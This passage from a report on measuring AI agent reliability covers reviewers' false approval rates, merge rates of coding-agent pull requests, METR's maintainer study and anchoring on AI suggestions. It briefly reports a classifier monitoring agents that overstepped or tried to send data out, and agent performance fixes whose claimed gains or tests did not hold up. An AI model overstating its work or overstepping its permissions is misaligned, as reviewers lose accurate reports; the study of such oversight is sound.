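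None of this evidence comes from people approving shell commands, and reading a command is a different task from finding a shape in a picture. If the effect carries over, α rises as agents improve, and reviewers become more likely to miss each remaining fault.

### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

A seeding experiment estimates α for the faults that someone chose to plant. Real work contains a mixture, and its false approval rate is the weighted average

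α = w₁α₁ + w₂α₂ + …

where each w is the share of natural faults of one kind and each α is the rate at which reviewers approve that kind. Seeding can measure the αs but gives no information about the weights.

The weights matter because the rates vary so much between defects. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task and 8% of those in a task called Conflicts, a difference that did not appear in the pilot. If 80% of an agent's faults were like the billing defects and 20% were like the Conflicts defects, α would be about 0.38. With the proportions reversed, it would be about 0.79.

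People who plant errors tend to insert something wrong, but work can also be faulty because something is missing. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. Seven errors were missed by every reviewer, and all seven were omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar weakness in AI judges of clinical notes. With one common grading method, the judge scored the faulty note below the correct version about 89% of the time when content had been added or altered, but only 57% of the time when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. Both studies tested AI reviewers, and people may miss different kinds of errors. Litvak also says that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers.

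Limited evidence suggests that artificial faults are easier to catch than real ones. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company, but 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. However, the two sets contained different kinds of action, so the gap may not be due to whether the faults were planted, and the 17% figure is based on only about nine misses.

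Evans and colleagues largely avoided the problem by planting real cancers, some from mammograms that radiologists had originally read as normal. A software team could similarly plant harmful commands from its own incident records. Those records would still lack the faults that nobody has noticed, which are probably the hardest to see.

### Does seeding change vigilance?

Planting faults makes faults more common, which alone can make reviewers more alert. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a T or an O among similar letters. Each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. In one experiment, the researchers mixed 50 extra displays with targets into 150 ordinary ones, and 80% of the extra targets were of one kind. Detection of that kind in the ordinary displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of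 the other kind rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could have been chance. In an earlier experiment, detection did not improve for a target that never appeared in the extra displays.

Even students who got no feedback improved on the frequently planted target, so keeping quiet about the planted cases doesn't remove the effect. A team that plants many faults may therefore measure an α that is too low for its normal work, and especially low for faults that resemble the planted ones. Participants who know about the faults may change their behaviour further. In the coding experiment, people saw their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. One participant reported suspecting "a trap in the questions" and checking more thoroughly. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

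Airports use this effect on purpose. Many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of weapons or explosives into X-rays of real luggage and tells screeners at once when they have spotted a planted one. Its main uses are training and monitoring, but Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted it. Extra targets may also increase false alarms. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to improve the detection of rare targets, and the only one that worked, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, led to more false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase, but their task produced hardly any false alarms to begin with.

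Planting faults sparingly, as Evans and colleagues did, gives a better measurement but takes much longer. At one planted fault per 1,000 reviewed actions, a team must review 100,000 actions to collect the 100 faults needed to estimate α to within ten points.

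## Does a merged code change show that the agent was right?

Merges are easy to count because GitHub keeps a public record of them, so researchers often compare coding agents by merge rate, the share of their pull requests that developers merge. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), developers merged 71.5% of 33,596 pull requests from five agents. The rate ranged from 43.0% for GitHub's Copilot to 82.6% for OpenAI's Codex.

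A merge rate is an approval rate, r, so it can overstate or understate an agent's reliability, because developers may merge faulty code and reject sound code. Merges do carry some information about whether the code is sound. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that each additional failed automated check was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge. How much more a merge shows about the code depends on who decides whether to merge it and what they look at.

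### Who merges the code

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, checked who merged a sample of 2,019 pull requests by developers who use Claude Code. In 95% of cases, the account that opened the pull request also merged it, and in 90% no other account had approved it. The median time from opening to merging was under half an hour. Such a merge shows that the developer considered the work done, but some of these changes may have had no human review.

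Hua also used a natural experiment to test whether a better model gets more code merged. In June 2026, a US export control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. The same developers' merge rate was only 1.4 points higher with Fable 5 than without it (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3).

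Hua suspects that the older model could already do most of what developers ask of agents. A small discrimination gap, Δ, could also explain the result, because the merge rate moves by only Δ times the change in true reliability. If Δ were 0.2, a 10-point improvement in reliability would raise the merge rate by 2 points, well inside Hua's interval. However, the share of pull requests with a failed automated check didn't fall after five other model upgrades. That favours Hua's explanation, because careless reviewing doesn't affect automated checks.

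Differences in merge rate also partly reflect the projects that agents work in. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), which covers code that sets up servers and networks, pull requests from undisclosed agents had a merge rate 8.5 points higher than those from people overall, but 4.0 points lower within the same repository (a project's store of code). In Hua's data, Opus 4.8's merge rate was 2.6 points higher than Fable 5's overall, but only 0.9 points higher within the same developer and repository, a difference that could be chance. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that attributes of the submitter dominated the outcome for people and agents alike, so ranking agents by merge rate partly ranks their users.

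### Merged fixes that did not work

To find out whether merged code was right, someone has to run it. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for performance fixes, which are meant to make a program faster or use fewer resources. These fixes suit the purpose because anyone can measure whether the program got faster. They selected 1,262 performance fixes by six agents in 582 repositories from a set of 71,677 agent pull requests. Of the 1,105 that were no longer open, 57% had been merged.

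They rebuilt 30 of the merged fixes and timed the same operation before and after each change, running each version 12 times at each of three workload sizes. A fix counted as successful if it cut the running time at the largest size by at least 5%, by more than chance would explain, and reached any figure that its description claimed. Of the 30 fixes, 18 succeeded and 3 produced a real gain that was smaller than claimed. The other 9 showed no significant gain or made the program slower.

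Qi and colleagues also generated tests for the changed lines and ran them on both versions. In 14 of the 30 fixes, the new code behaved differently in a way the description didn't mention. In 10 of those, it failed or returned a different result on inputs the function was meant to handle. One fix made a lookup 4.8 times faster on 600 keys, but the lookup could miss a key that was there. Another changed a rate limiter so that it let a blocked client through when more than 1,024 clients were active.

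In 17 of the 28 fixes where the agent's own tests were run on the old code, the tests passed there too, so they couldn't show whether the fix had done anything. Not every developer looked closely, either. The owner of an audio project merged a 19-line Codex fix without comment four minutes after it was opened. The fix was supposed to reuse a stored result, but it never stored one, so the program kept repeating the calculation.

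### Why these are not population rates

Qi and colleagues chose the 30 merged fixes by judgement from 216 that changed at least one test file. A fix was eligible only if they could build the project with their tools and run the fix without a network, graphics processor, user interface or database. These criteria favour small, self-contained changes, whose gains disappear most easily, so 9 failures in 30 may overstate the problem.

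Qi and colleagues chose the rejected fixes differently. They drew 30 at random, in set proportions by programming language, from those whose descriptions reported a measurement. Seven would not run. For the other 23, an AI agent ran each version three times, and in 16 cases it had to build the workload itself. A claim held up if the measured gain was at least half the claimed one. Six claims held up, four partly held up and 13 failed. Qi and colleagues draw no conclusion from the contrast between 18 of 30 and 6 of 23, because the selection, the measurements and the pass marks all differed.

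Even a random sample of merged fixes would not give the false approval rate. It would show what share of merged work is faulty, while α is the share of faulty work that gets merged. Calculating α takes a sample from each side of the decision. Suppose developers merge 570 of 1,000 changes, and that random samples show 70% of the merged changes and 40% of the others to be sound:

| | Sound | Faulty | Total |
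|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Merged | 399 | 171 | 570 |
| Not merged | 172 | 258 | 430 |
| Total | 571 | 429 | 1,000 |

In this constructed case, s is 399/571, or 0.70, and α is 171/429, or 0.40.

### Faults that surface after the merge

Other researchers have studied many more merges with cruder measures, the crudest being whether developers later undo the change. Hua found that developers undid only 17 of 5,878 merged pull requests (0.3%) within 30 days.

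In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) found that 4.5% of 4,505 merged agent pull requests were followed within 30 days by another pull request that repaired what the merge had broken. The odds of such a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges as for people's in the same repositories and period. They treat the repair rates as minimums because their method misses later repairs and repairs made in other files.

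In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents in Python projects. They ran SonarQube, a program that scans code for likely problems, on the code just before and after each merge. Of these fixes, 190 (16%) introduced at least one new problem. Of the 1,190 new problems, 1,059 were "code smells", signs that code will be hard to maintain, such as repeated text or overly complicated functions. Only 48 were bugs, but SonarQube put 41 of them in its most severe class. Almost half of the bugs were calls that passed a function the wrong number of arguments, which can crash the program. Agents that introduced more problems had mostly made larger changes, and the differences between agents were not significant after adjusting for size.

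The share was much higher with another scanner, Pylint. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports new Pylint issues in 54% of 239 merged refactorings, which are changes meant to reorganise code without altering what it does. More than half of those refactorings also removed old issues.

The share of merges with something wrong therefore ranges from 0.3% to 54%, depending largely on what counts as wrong. Scanner warnings are not confirmed faults, and counting reversals misses faults that nobody noticed or that someone repaired in another way. Cynthia and colleagues didn't scan rejected fixes, so we can't tell from their results whether merged fixes are cleaner than rejected ones, which is what Δ would measure.

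### Acceptance follows the agent's track record

If merges reflected the quality of each fix, the fix itself should predict the outcome. Qi and colleagues found that the history of the repository predicted it better. The merge rate rose with the number of the same agent's pull requests that the repository had already merged:

| Agent's record in the repository | Merge rate |
|---|---:|
| No earlier pull requests | 37% |
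| Earlier pull requests, none merged | 31% |
| 1–4 merged | 51% |
| 5–19 merged | 58% |
| 20 or more merged | 70% |

Developers also merged performance fixes more often in repositories that had accepted a larger share of earlier agent pull requests. They merged 33% of the fixes in repositories where at most 40% of those earlier pull requests had been merged, and 84% where over 90% had been. Qi and colleagues detected no link between whether a fix was merged and the kind of inefficiency it addressed or whether it included tests. They also detected no link with whether a measurement was attached, once they accounted for which agent wrote the fix.

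The code did matter in one respect, because merged fixes deleted more relative to what they added than rejected fixes did. It may also have mattered in ways that the researchers' categories missed. A language model compared 40 pairs of fixes, each with one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same repository. It chose the merged fix in 33 pairs without being given the outcomes.

An effect of track record isn't necessarily bias. An agent with 20 merged changes may be better at working on that project, and a maintainer (someone responsible for the project) who has seen it do well has reason to expect more good work. The record also partly reflects one person's habits, since users of Codex, Cursor and Claude Code usually merge their own agent's fixes. But if trust influences the decision, a few lenient early merges could raise an agent's later merge rate without any improvement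 in its work.

A case from the crewAI project suggests that who proposes a change can matter more than what the change does. The agent Devin proposed deleting two lines of code that it said duplicated some text. The pull request received an automated review but no approval, and Devin closed it for inactivity after eight days. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that.

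Qi and colleagues compared 1,059 agent and 953 human pull requests in crewAI and four other repositories, and found that 41% of the agent pull requests were merged, compared with 80% of the human ones. Among those approved by a third party, the rates were almost equal, at 95% and 96%. Agent pull requests received this approval less often, and only 12% of those without it were merged. Human pull requests without approval still had a merge rate of 61%, mostly because the people who wrote them merged them themselves. Part of the difference in merge rates therefore comes from who is able to merge.

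### Rejections that say little about the agent

Qi and colleagues tested 23 rejected claims and found that six held up, so the maintainers turned down some real gains. Most of the claims did not hold up, and six of the failed fixes made the program slower, one of them by a factor of 80 on a small query. The maintainers may not have known this, because 61% of all the rejections gave no reason and only 3% of the discussions included a request for a measurement.

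Some pull requests are closed without a verdict on the code. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected agent pull requests and found that the agent had clearly failed in 35.7%. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work or going inactive, and 33.1% had no visible reason.

The sample came from a dataset in which 37% of pull requests were rejected. If the sample's proportions hold across that dataset, clear failures make up about 13% of all pull requests, or 25% counting every unexplained rejection as a failure. Treating every rejection as an agent's mistake would give a failure rate of 37%.

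Merges can also give the agent too much credit, because the final code may be sound only because a reviewer helped. In 15.4% of 364 merged pull requests, a reviewer had given feedback that the agent acted on or had added code. This was true of 29 of Copilot's 49 merges but only one of Codex's 167.

### METR's golden baseline

METR's maintainer study can be used to estimate s, the rate at which maintainers accept sound work. Four active maintainers of three open-source projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches, or proposed code changes, written by AI agents. All but 31 of these patches had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real GitHub issues, and METR left the reviews of those 31 out of its main results. The maintainers also reviewed 47 "golden patches", which humans had written for issues in the same benchmark and the projects had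 merged months or years before. METR did not tell the maintainers where any patch came from.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the golden patches. They were usually close to accepting the rest, since they rated about 85% of golden patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. METR divides the agents' scores by this 68% baseline, so a model whose patches maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%.

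This is the Rogan–Gladen correction with α set to zero. If the golden patches are all sound, the baseline is s, and the correction becomes:

θ = (r − 0)/(s − 0) = 0.34/0.68 = 0.50

Setting α to zero assumes that maintainers accept no faulty patches. If they accepted 10% of them, the estimate would be (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10), or 41%, and if they accepted 20%, it would be 29%. The true α may be fairly low, because METR counts every patch that fails the automatic tests as rejected. If half of the faulty patches passed the tests and maintainers accepted a fifth of those, α would be 0.10. But the study can't show how often maintainers accept faulty patches that pass the tests, because it had no other check on which of those patches were faulty.

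The estimate of s is also uncertain. It comes from 47 patches, so given sampling error alone, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere between about 55% and 81%. A rate of 55% would raise the adjusted score from 50% to 62%, and a rate of 81% would lower it to 42%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty. The correction also assumes that maintainers accept sound code from agents as often as sound code from people. If agents' working code tends to be wordier or to ignore the project's conventions, s would be lower for agents and the adjusted score would be too low.

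After the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rates averaged 24 points below the automatic test scores. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. They judged that some of these didn't solve the original problem, which would make them faulty by any definition. METR also found that acceptance by maintainers was improving more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but it considers this weak evidence because the result depends on which models are included.

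The decisions were hypothetical, and nobody had to maintain the code afterwards. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automated checks, although METR told them the patches had passed tests. They may have recognised some golden patches, which would make the baseline too high. Agents had one attempt at each issue, while a human contributor would normally revise the code after feedback, so METR doesn't present the result as a limit on what agents can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is well behind the models Hua studied.

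### When rejecting working code is not a mistake

A maintainer might object that working code can still deserve rejection. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) summarises research from before coding agents, which found that most of the problems reviewers identified in industrial and student reviews concerned how easy the code was to understand and change, rather than functional defects. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) adds that review spreads knowledge through a team and lets the team control what enters the project. A maintainer who rejects a correct patch because nobody else could maintain it may be doing the job well.

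Whether such a rejection counts as an error depends on the definition of "sound". Suppose 80 of an agent's 100 patches work, 50 of those also meet the project's standards, and a maintainer accepts exactly those 50. If sound code only has to work, the agent's reliability is 80%, and the maintainer's s is 50/80, or 0.63. If it must also meet the standards, the agent's reliability is 50% and the maintainer has made no mistakes.

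The objection affects METR's baseline too. Projects raise their standards over time, so a patch that was good enough when it was merged may not be now. If all the rejected golden patches fell short of current standards, the maintainers were right to reject them, and there would be no reason to divide the agent's raw score of 34% by 0.68. If the maintainers differed in taste from the colleagues who had merged the patches, the rejections were partly noise, and some correction is justified. METR's data can't separate these explanations, because each patch had only one reviewer.

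The objection is more convincing for METR's maintainers than for most merges on GitHub. Developers who merge their own agent's work within half an hour probably aren't judging it by a strict standard of maintainability. The merged fixes that Cynthia and colleagues scanned added more than a thousand code smells.

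## How does seeing the agent's proposal change the verdict?

The maintainers in METR's study did not know which patches came from agents. Most people who review an agent's work do know, and they usually see its answer before forming their own. Suppose a support ticket could reasonably count as "billing" or "technical fault". A reviewer might choose "billing" on a blank form but leave "technical fault" in place if the agent had already filled it in.

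This is anchoring, and it is strongest when the suggested answer is plausible. Automation bias is the related tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes how it can lead to errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm. A user who approves a harmful command because the agent recommended it makes the first kind of error, and one who doesn't look closely because no warning appeared makes the second.

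### Review bias and incorporation bias

In one version of this problem in medical research, called review bias, the person who reads the reference standard already knows the result of the index test. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, give the example of a study that compared ultrasound scans of the veins with venograms, X-rays taken with a contrast dye. Nothing in the study indicated that the venogram readers were unaware of the ultrasound results, and a reader who knows the ultrasound was positive may search the venogram more closely.

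Incorporation bias occurs when the test being evaluated forms part of the reference standard. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of how well X-rays and CT scans detect a blocked shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. The study treated the surgeons' decision to operate as the truth, but the surgeons had looked at the same images before deciding.

Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, count review bias as a form of incorporation bias, because an expert who has seen the test result may well use it. Both biases make sensitivity and specificity look higher than they are. In one of their examples, two cardiologists looked at chest X-rays when deciding which patients had heart failure. An enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure, which mainly shows that the cardiologists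 gave it a lot of weight. The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013) found consistent evidence for several other biases, but not for these two.

When a person checks an agent's labels, the agent's label is the index test and the person's final label is the reference. Review bias arises if the person sees the agent's label before choosing their own, and incorporation bias arises if the software keeps the agent's label unless someone changes it.

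Permission prompts and code review are harder to fit into this scheme because the reviewer has to see the command or code they are judging. But they don't have to see the agent's explanation, its claim that the tests pass, or another model's risk rating, any of which can anchor their verdict.

### Labels that follow the suggestions

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how far suggestions move people's labels. In the preregistered experiment, 410 annotators produced over 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Annotators marked which of 20 themes, such as mistrust or the influence of family and friends, each excerpt contained.

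Five people labelled each excerpt without help, and a theme counted as present if at least three of them chose it. Other groups of five labelled the same excerpts with suggestions from GPT-4, which appeared in one of three ways:

- as a line of text headed "Suggested tags"
- as the same line headed "Suggested tags from AI"
- as highlighting already applied to the suggested answers

Schroeder and colleagues repeated the plain-text version with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1 70B, and with a second set of conversations from Boston.

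When annotators did not see GPT-4's suggestions, their majority choices matched only 40% of its labels. When they saw the suggestions, the majority agreed with 81% to 87%, depending on the display, so saying that the labels came from AI changed agreement by at most a few percentage points. Annotators who saw Llama's suggestions agreed with 65% of them.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored the same model answers against both sets of human labels. They used F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it found. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels made with its suggestions. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

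GPT-4's F1 rose most where people and GPT-4 had originally disagreed. On the theme of trust and relationships with community organisations, it went from 0.28 against the unassisted labels to 0.82 against the labels made with suggestions. On discussion of life after the pandemic, it was 0.81 against both. The suggestions would also have changed what a researcher concluded about the conversations. The unassisted majority identified 4 of the 200 excerpts as showing people basing their vaccine decisions on data, while the majority with plain-text suggestions identified 19.

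A majority vote can magnify anchoring. If every suggested label were equally convincing and the five annotators decided independently, the majority would accept 40% of the suggestions when each person accepted about 45%, and 84% when each person accepted about 70%. A rise of 25 points among individuals would become a rise of 44 points in the final labels. These figures are rough because real suggestions vary in how convincing they are.

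The annotators gave little sign that anything was wrong. With suggestions, they felt more confident and failed attention checks no more often than without them. They were also no faster, though some of the extra time may have gone to answering a question about the quality of the suggestions.

The participants were paid crowdworkers doing a subjective task, and Schroeder and colleagues think experts might be less suggestible. The models are also old, and people may have more reason to accept suggestions from a current one. Because the themes have no objectively correct answers, the experiment can't show whether the suggestions made the labels better or worse.

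### Catching suggestions that are wrong

When a task has known correct answers, researchers can tell which suggestions people should have rejected. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, and experts had already established the right values.

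Everyone saw the same ten tables. The researchers randomly varied three things:

- whether people who rejected a figure had to enter the correct one
- whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong
- whether the most accurate 10% of participants would earn a bonus

They measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggestion.

None of the three made much difference to accuracy. People who had to enter a correction rejected fewer suggestions, both right and wrong, which raised the correct acceptance rate s and the false approval rate α. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for who the participants were and how long they took. The bonus and the first three suggestions had no clear effect. Rejecting every suggestion would have given an accuracy of 57%, only about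 ten points lower than the reviewers achieved.

The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of figures with a misspelt or invented value and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. On one table, only 21% accepted a correct suggestion because seeing why it was right required knowing two ways of accounting for electricity. With just ten tables, these rates may reflect the particular tables as much as the kinds of error.

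Beck and colleagues had surveyed 1,230 of the participants about AI a week earlier. Those with a more favourable view of AI accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. This comparison was not randomised, so another difference between the groups could explain the result. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those with the more favourable view.

The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, which Beck and colleagues regret. Someone who accepted a wrong figure may have trusted the AI or made the same mistake reading the table. Most of the experiments that planted faults in code and medical messages also lacked such a group, so they don't show how many faults people missed because they saw the proposal.

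### A model of adoption

A simple model shows what anchoring does to the measured reliability. Suppose that a reviewer adopts the agent's proposal without judging it with probability λ, and otherwise judges it as they would have done alone. Adopting a proposal means approving it, so both approval rates move towards 1:

s′ = λ + (1 − λ)s

α′ = λ + (1 − λ)α

Subtracting the second from the first gives the new discrimination gap:

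Δ′ = (1 − λ)Δ

If an agent's true reliability θ is 80%, a hypothetical reviewer with s = 0.90 and α = 0.20 who judges alone approves 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20, or 76% of its work. With anchoring at λ = 0.5, s′ is 0.95, α′ is 0.60 and the approval rate rises to 88%. The reviewer in this report's opening table has these same error rates, so anchoring alone could produce them in a fairly careful reviewer. The gap Δ also falls from 0.70 to 0.35, so a 10-point difference in two agents' true reliability would appear as a 3.5-point difference in approval rates instead of 7.

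The approval rate is 4 points too low without anchoring and 8 points too high with it. With weaker anchoring (λ = 1/6), the rate would be exactly right, but the reviewer would be approving a third of the faulty work.

An experiment with deliberately wrong proposals suggests how large λ can be. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

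In the adoption model, a reader gives the right rating with probability λ + (1 − λ)p when the suggestion is right and (1 − λ)p when it is wrong, where p is the reader's accuracy alone. The difference between the two is λ:

| Radiologists | Right when suggestion right | Right when suggestion wrong | Implied λ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.60 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.57 |
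| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.37 |

The calculation assumes that the images with wrong suggestions were no harder than the others. Almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong, which may not be true of a real product, so the review warns against applying the figures to practice.

The value of λ also varies from case to case. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 42%. If reviewers mostly adopt proposals when they are unsure, the verdicts they give up would have been little better than guesses, so Δ shrinks by less than the model predicts. But reviewers are least sure about subtle faults, so anchoring would hide those in particular.

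People also move towards advice from other people. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made a numerical forecast, saw a recommendation and could then revise their forecast. On average, they moved 38% to 41% of the way towards an AI's recommendation and 44% of the way towards a human expert's. Replacing the human reviewer with a model doesn't remove the problem. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) found that language models shift their ratings towards an earlier score even when it appears only as background information.

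### Scoring a check whose flags the reviewers saw

Anchoring distorts results more when human verdicts are used to score an automatic check. In the earlier constructed example, the check had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 20% of the actions were faulty. When scored against reviewers who judged independently (s = 0.95, α = 0.30), the check had an apparent sensitivity of only 72%.

Now suppose the reviewers see the check's flags and adopt its verdict with probability λ = 0.8. The check flags 260 of 1,000 actions. Reviewers reject 208 of these because of the flag. They judge the other 52 themselves and reject half, as they do when working alone, which brings the total to 234. Of the 740 actions the check passes, they reject only 10. The check's apparent sensitivity is therefore 234/244, or about 96%, which is higher than its true sensitivity of 90%.

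The two biases cancel at a λ of about 0.55 for sensitivity and about 0.39 for specificity, so no single λ makes both figures right.

The same calculation works for a check that flags half of all actions at random:

| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Good check, apparent sensitivity | 72% | 89% | 96% |
| Good check, apparent specificity | 84% | 92% | 97% |
| Random check, apparent sensitivity | 50% | 87% | 96% |
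| Random check, apparent specificity | 50% | 69% | 85% |

With λ at 0.8, a random check appears to catch 96% of the faults, the same as the good check. Its apparent specificity is lower, at 85%, but that would not look alarming to a team that didn't know how the check worked.

### When a proposal informs the reviewer

People may follow a suggestion because it is right. When an AI points out something that a reviewer would have missed, the assisted verdict is more accurate than the one the reviewer would have reached alone.

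There is good evidence that seeing a proposal can make verdicts more accurate. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, 13 readers caught 54% of abnormal findings without AI assistance and 89% with it. If an abnormality counts as a fault, α fell from 0.46 to 0.12, s (the share of normal findings they passed) rose from 0.81 to 0.88, and the gap Δ more than doubled. The gains can be much smaller. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, accuracy rose by 3.1 percentage points among junior residents and 4.3 among senior residents. Consultants gained 1.6 points, which could be chance.

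The adoption model treats an agent's proposal as uninformative because it amounts to a claim that the work is sound, whether it is or not. A separate check's flag does carry information. If the constructed reviewers adopted the good check's verdicts 80% of the time, they would miss 28 of the 200 faults instead of 60. They would also reject 72 sound actions instead of 40, but their gap would still rise from 0.65 to 0.77. If they adopted the random check's verdicts at the same rate, their gap would fall to 0.13. The apparent sensitivity is 96% in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the check helped or misled the reviewers.

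Seeing a system's suggestions can therefore make people's verdicts more accurate but less suitable for scoring that system. Even if GPT-4's suggestions improved the labels in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, scoring GPT-4 against those labels would still count its mistakes as correct wherever people had adopted them.

When reviewers mark more errors after seeing an AI's findings, it is hard to tell afterwards whether the findings helped or biased them. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026), reviewers checked short generated video advertisements for product errors, such as an extra pocket on a pair of trousers. On 60 videos, reviewers who saw an AI judge's findings marked the product as wrong in 58% of the scenes. Two reviewers who later saw the same videos without the findings marked 26% on average. One person reviewed the videos both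 ways, two weeks apart, and marked 57% with the findings and 19% without.

Across the whole review round, the judge had flagged 70% of scenes. Roughly this difference could arise if reviewers adopted its verdicts about three-quarters of the time, or if it drew their attention to real defects. Extra time doesn't seem to explain the difference, since even the slower reviews without findings marked only 35% of scenes, compared with 65% for the assisted majority on the same videos.

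Reviewers accepted 75% of the judge's findings about the product. On a separate set of scenes, which people had labelled before any judge existed, only 46% of its flags were correct. The gap suggests over-trust, but the videos in the review round probably had more defects, which would make more of the flags correct. Reviewers also rejected 153 of the judge's 187 flags about pronunciation, so they didn't simply accept every flag they saw. Agarwaal and colleagues conclude that they can't tell how much of the acceptance was over-trust, because they have no blind labels for those videos. The comparison also wasn't randomised.

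### Separating help from bias

That study had no reference made independently of the judge. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a guideline for medical studies, asks researchers to report whether the people who set the reference standard were blinded to the AI's output.

Teams that evaluate language models don't always follow this rule. In *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), reviewers see an AI judge's candidate labels while they create the trusted labels used to decide which judges are good enough to use. To reduce automation bias, reviewers must select a label themselves instead of approving or rejecting the judge's. That may help, but annotators in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues also had to select their own labels when the suggestions appeared as text, and they still followed most of the suggestions.

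An independent reference shows which verdicts are right, but finding out why requires a blind arm, in which some reviewers judge the same cases without seeing the proposal. In the adoption model, comparing the two groups gives λ even when nobody knows the truth. If blind reviewers give the same answer as the agent 76% of the time, and reviewers who see the agent's answer approve it 88% of the time, λ is (0.88 − 0.76)/(1 − 0.76), or 0.5. This calculation treats all of the extra agreement as unthinking adoption, so it can't be used on its own to separate help from bias.

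Combining a blind arm with proposals that are known to be right or wrong can. Suppose that an independent reference shows that 80% of an agent's yes-or-no labels are right, and that reviewers' verdicts come out as follows:

| | Blind | Proposal shown |
|---|---:|---:|
| Approves right labels (s) | 80% | 95% |
| Approves wrong labels (α) | 40% | 60% |
| Accuracy of the reviewers' labels | 76% | 84% |
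| Agent's apparent reliability | 72% | 88% |

In this constructed case, seeing the proposal eliminated three-quarters of the wrong rejections (from 20% to 5%) but only a third of the correct ones (from 60% to 40%). Blindly adopting the proposals would have eliminated the same share of each, so the reviewers used some discernment. Their labels became 8 points more accurate, but the agent's apparent reliability went from 8 points too low to 8 points too high, so the estimate of its reliability did not improve.

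The effect of showing proposals depends on how accurate the agent is. With the same reviewers, showing them would make the reviewers' labels less accurate if fewer than about 57% of the agent's labels were right. A study with many deliberately wrong proposals, such as the one by Dratsch and colleagues, can therefore make assistance look more harmful than it would be with a good system. Its results need reweighting to match the real error rate.

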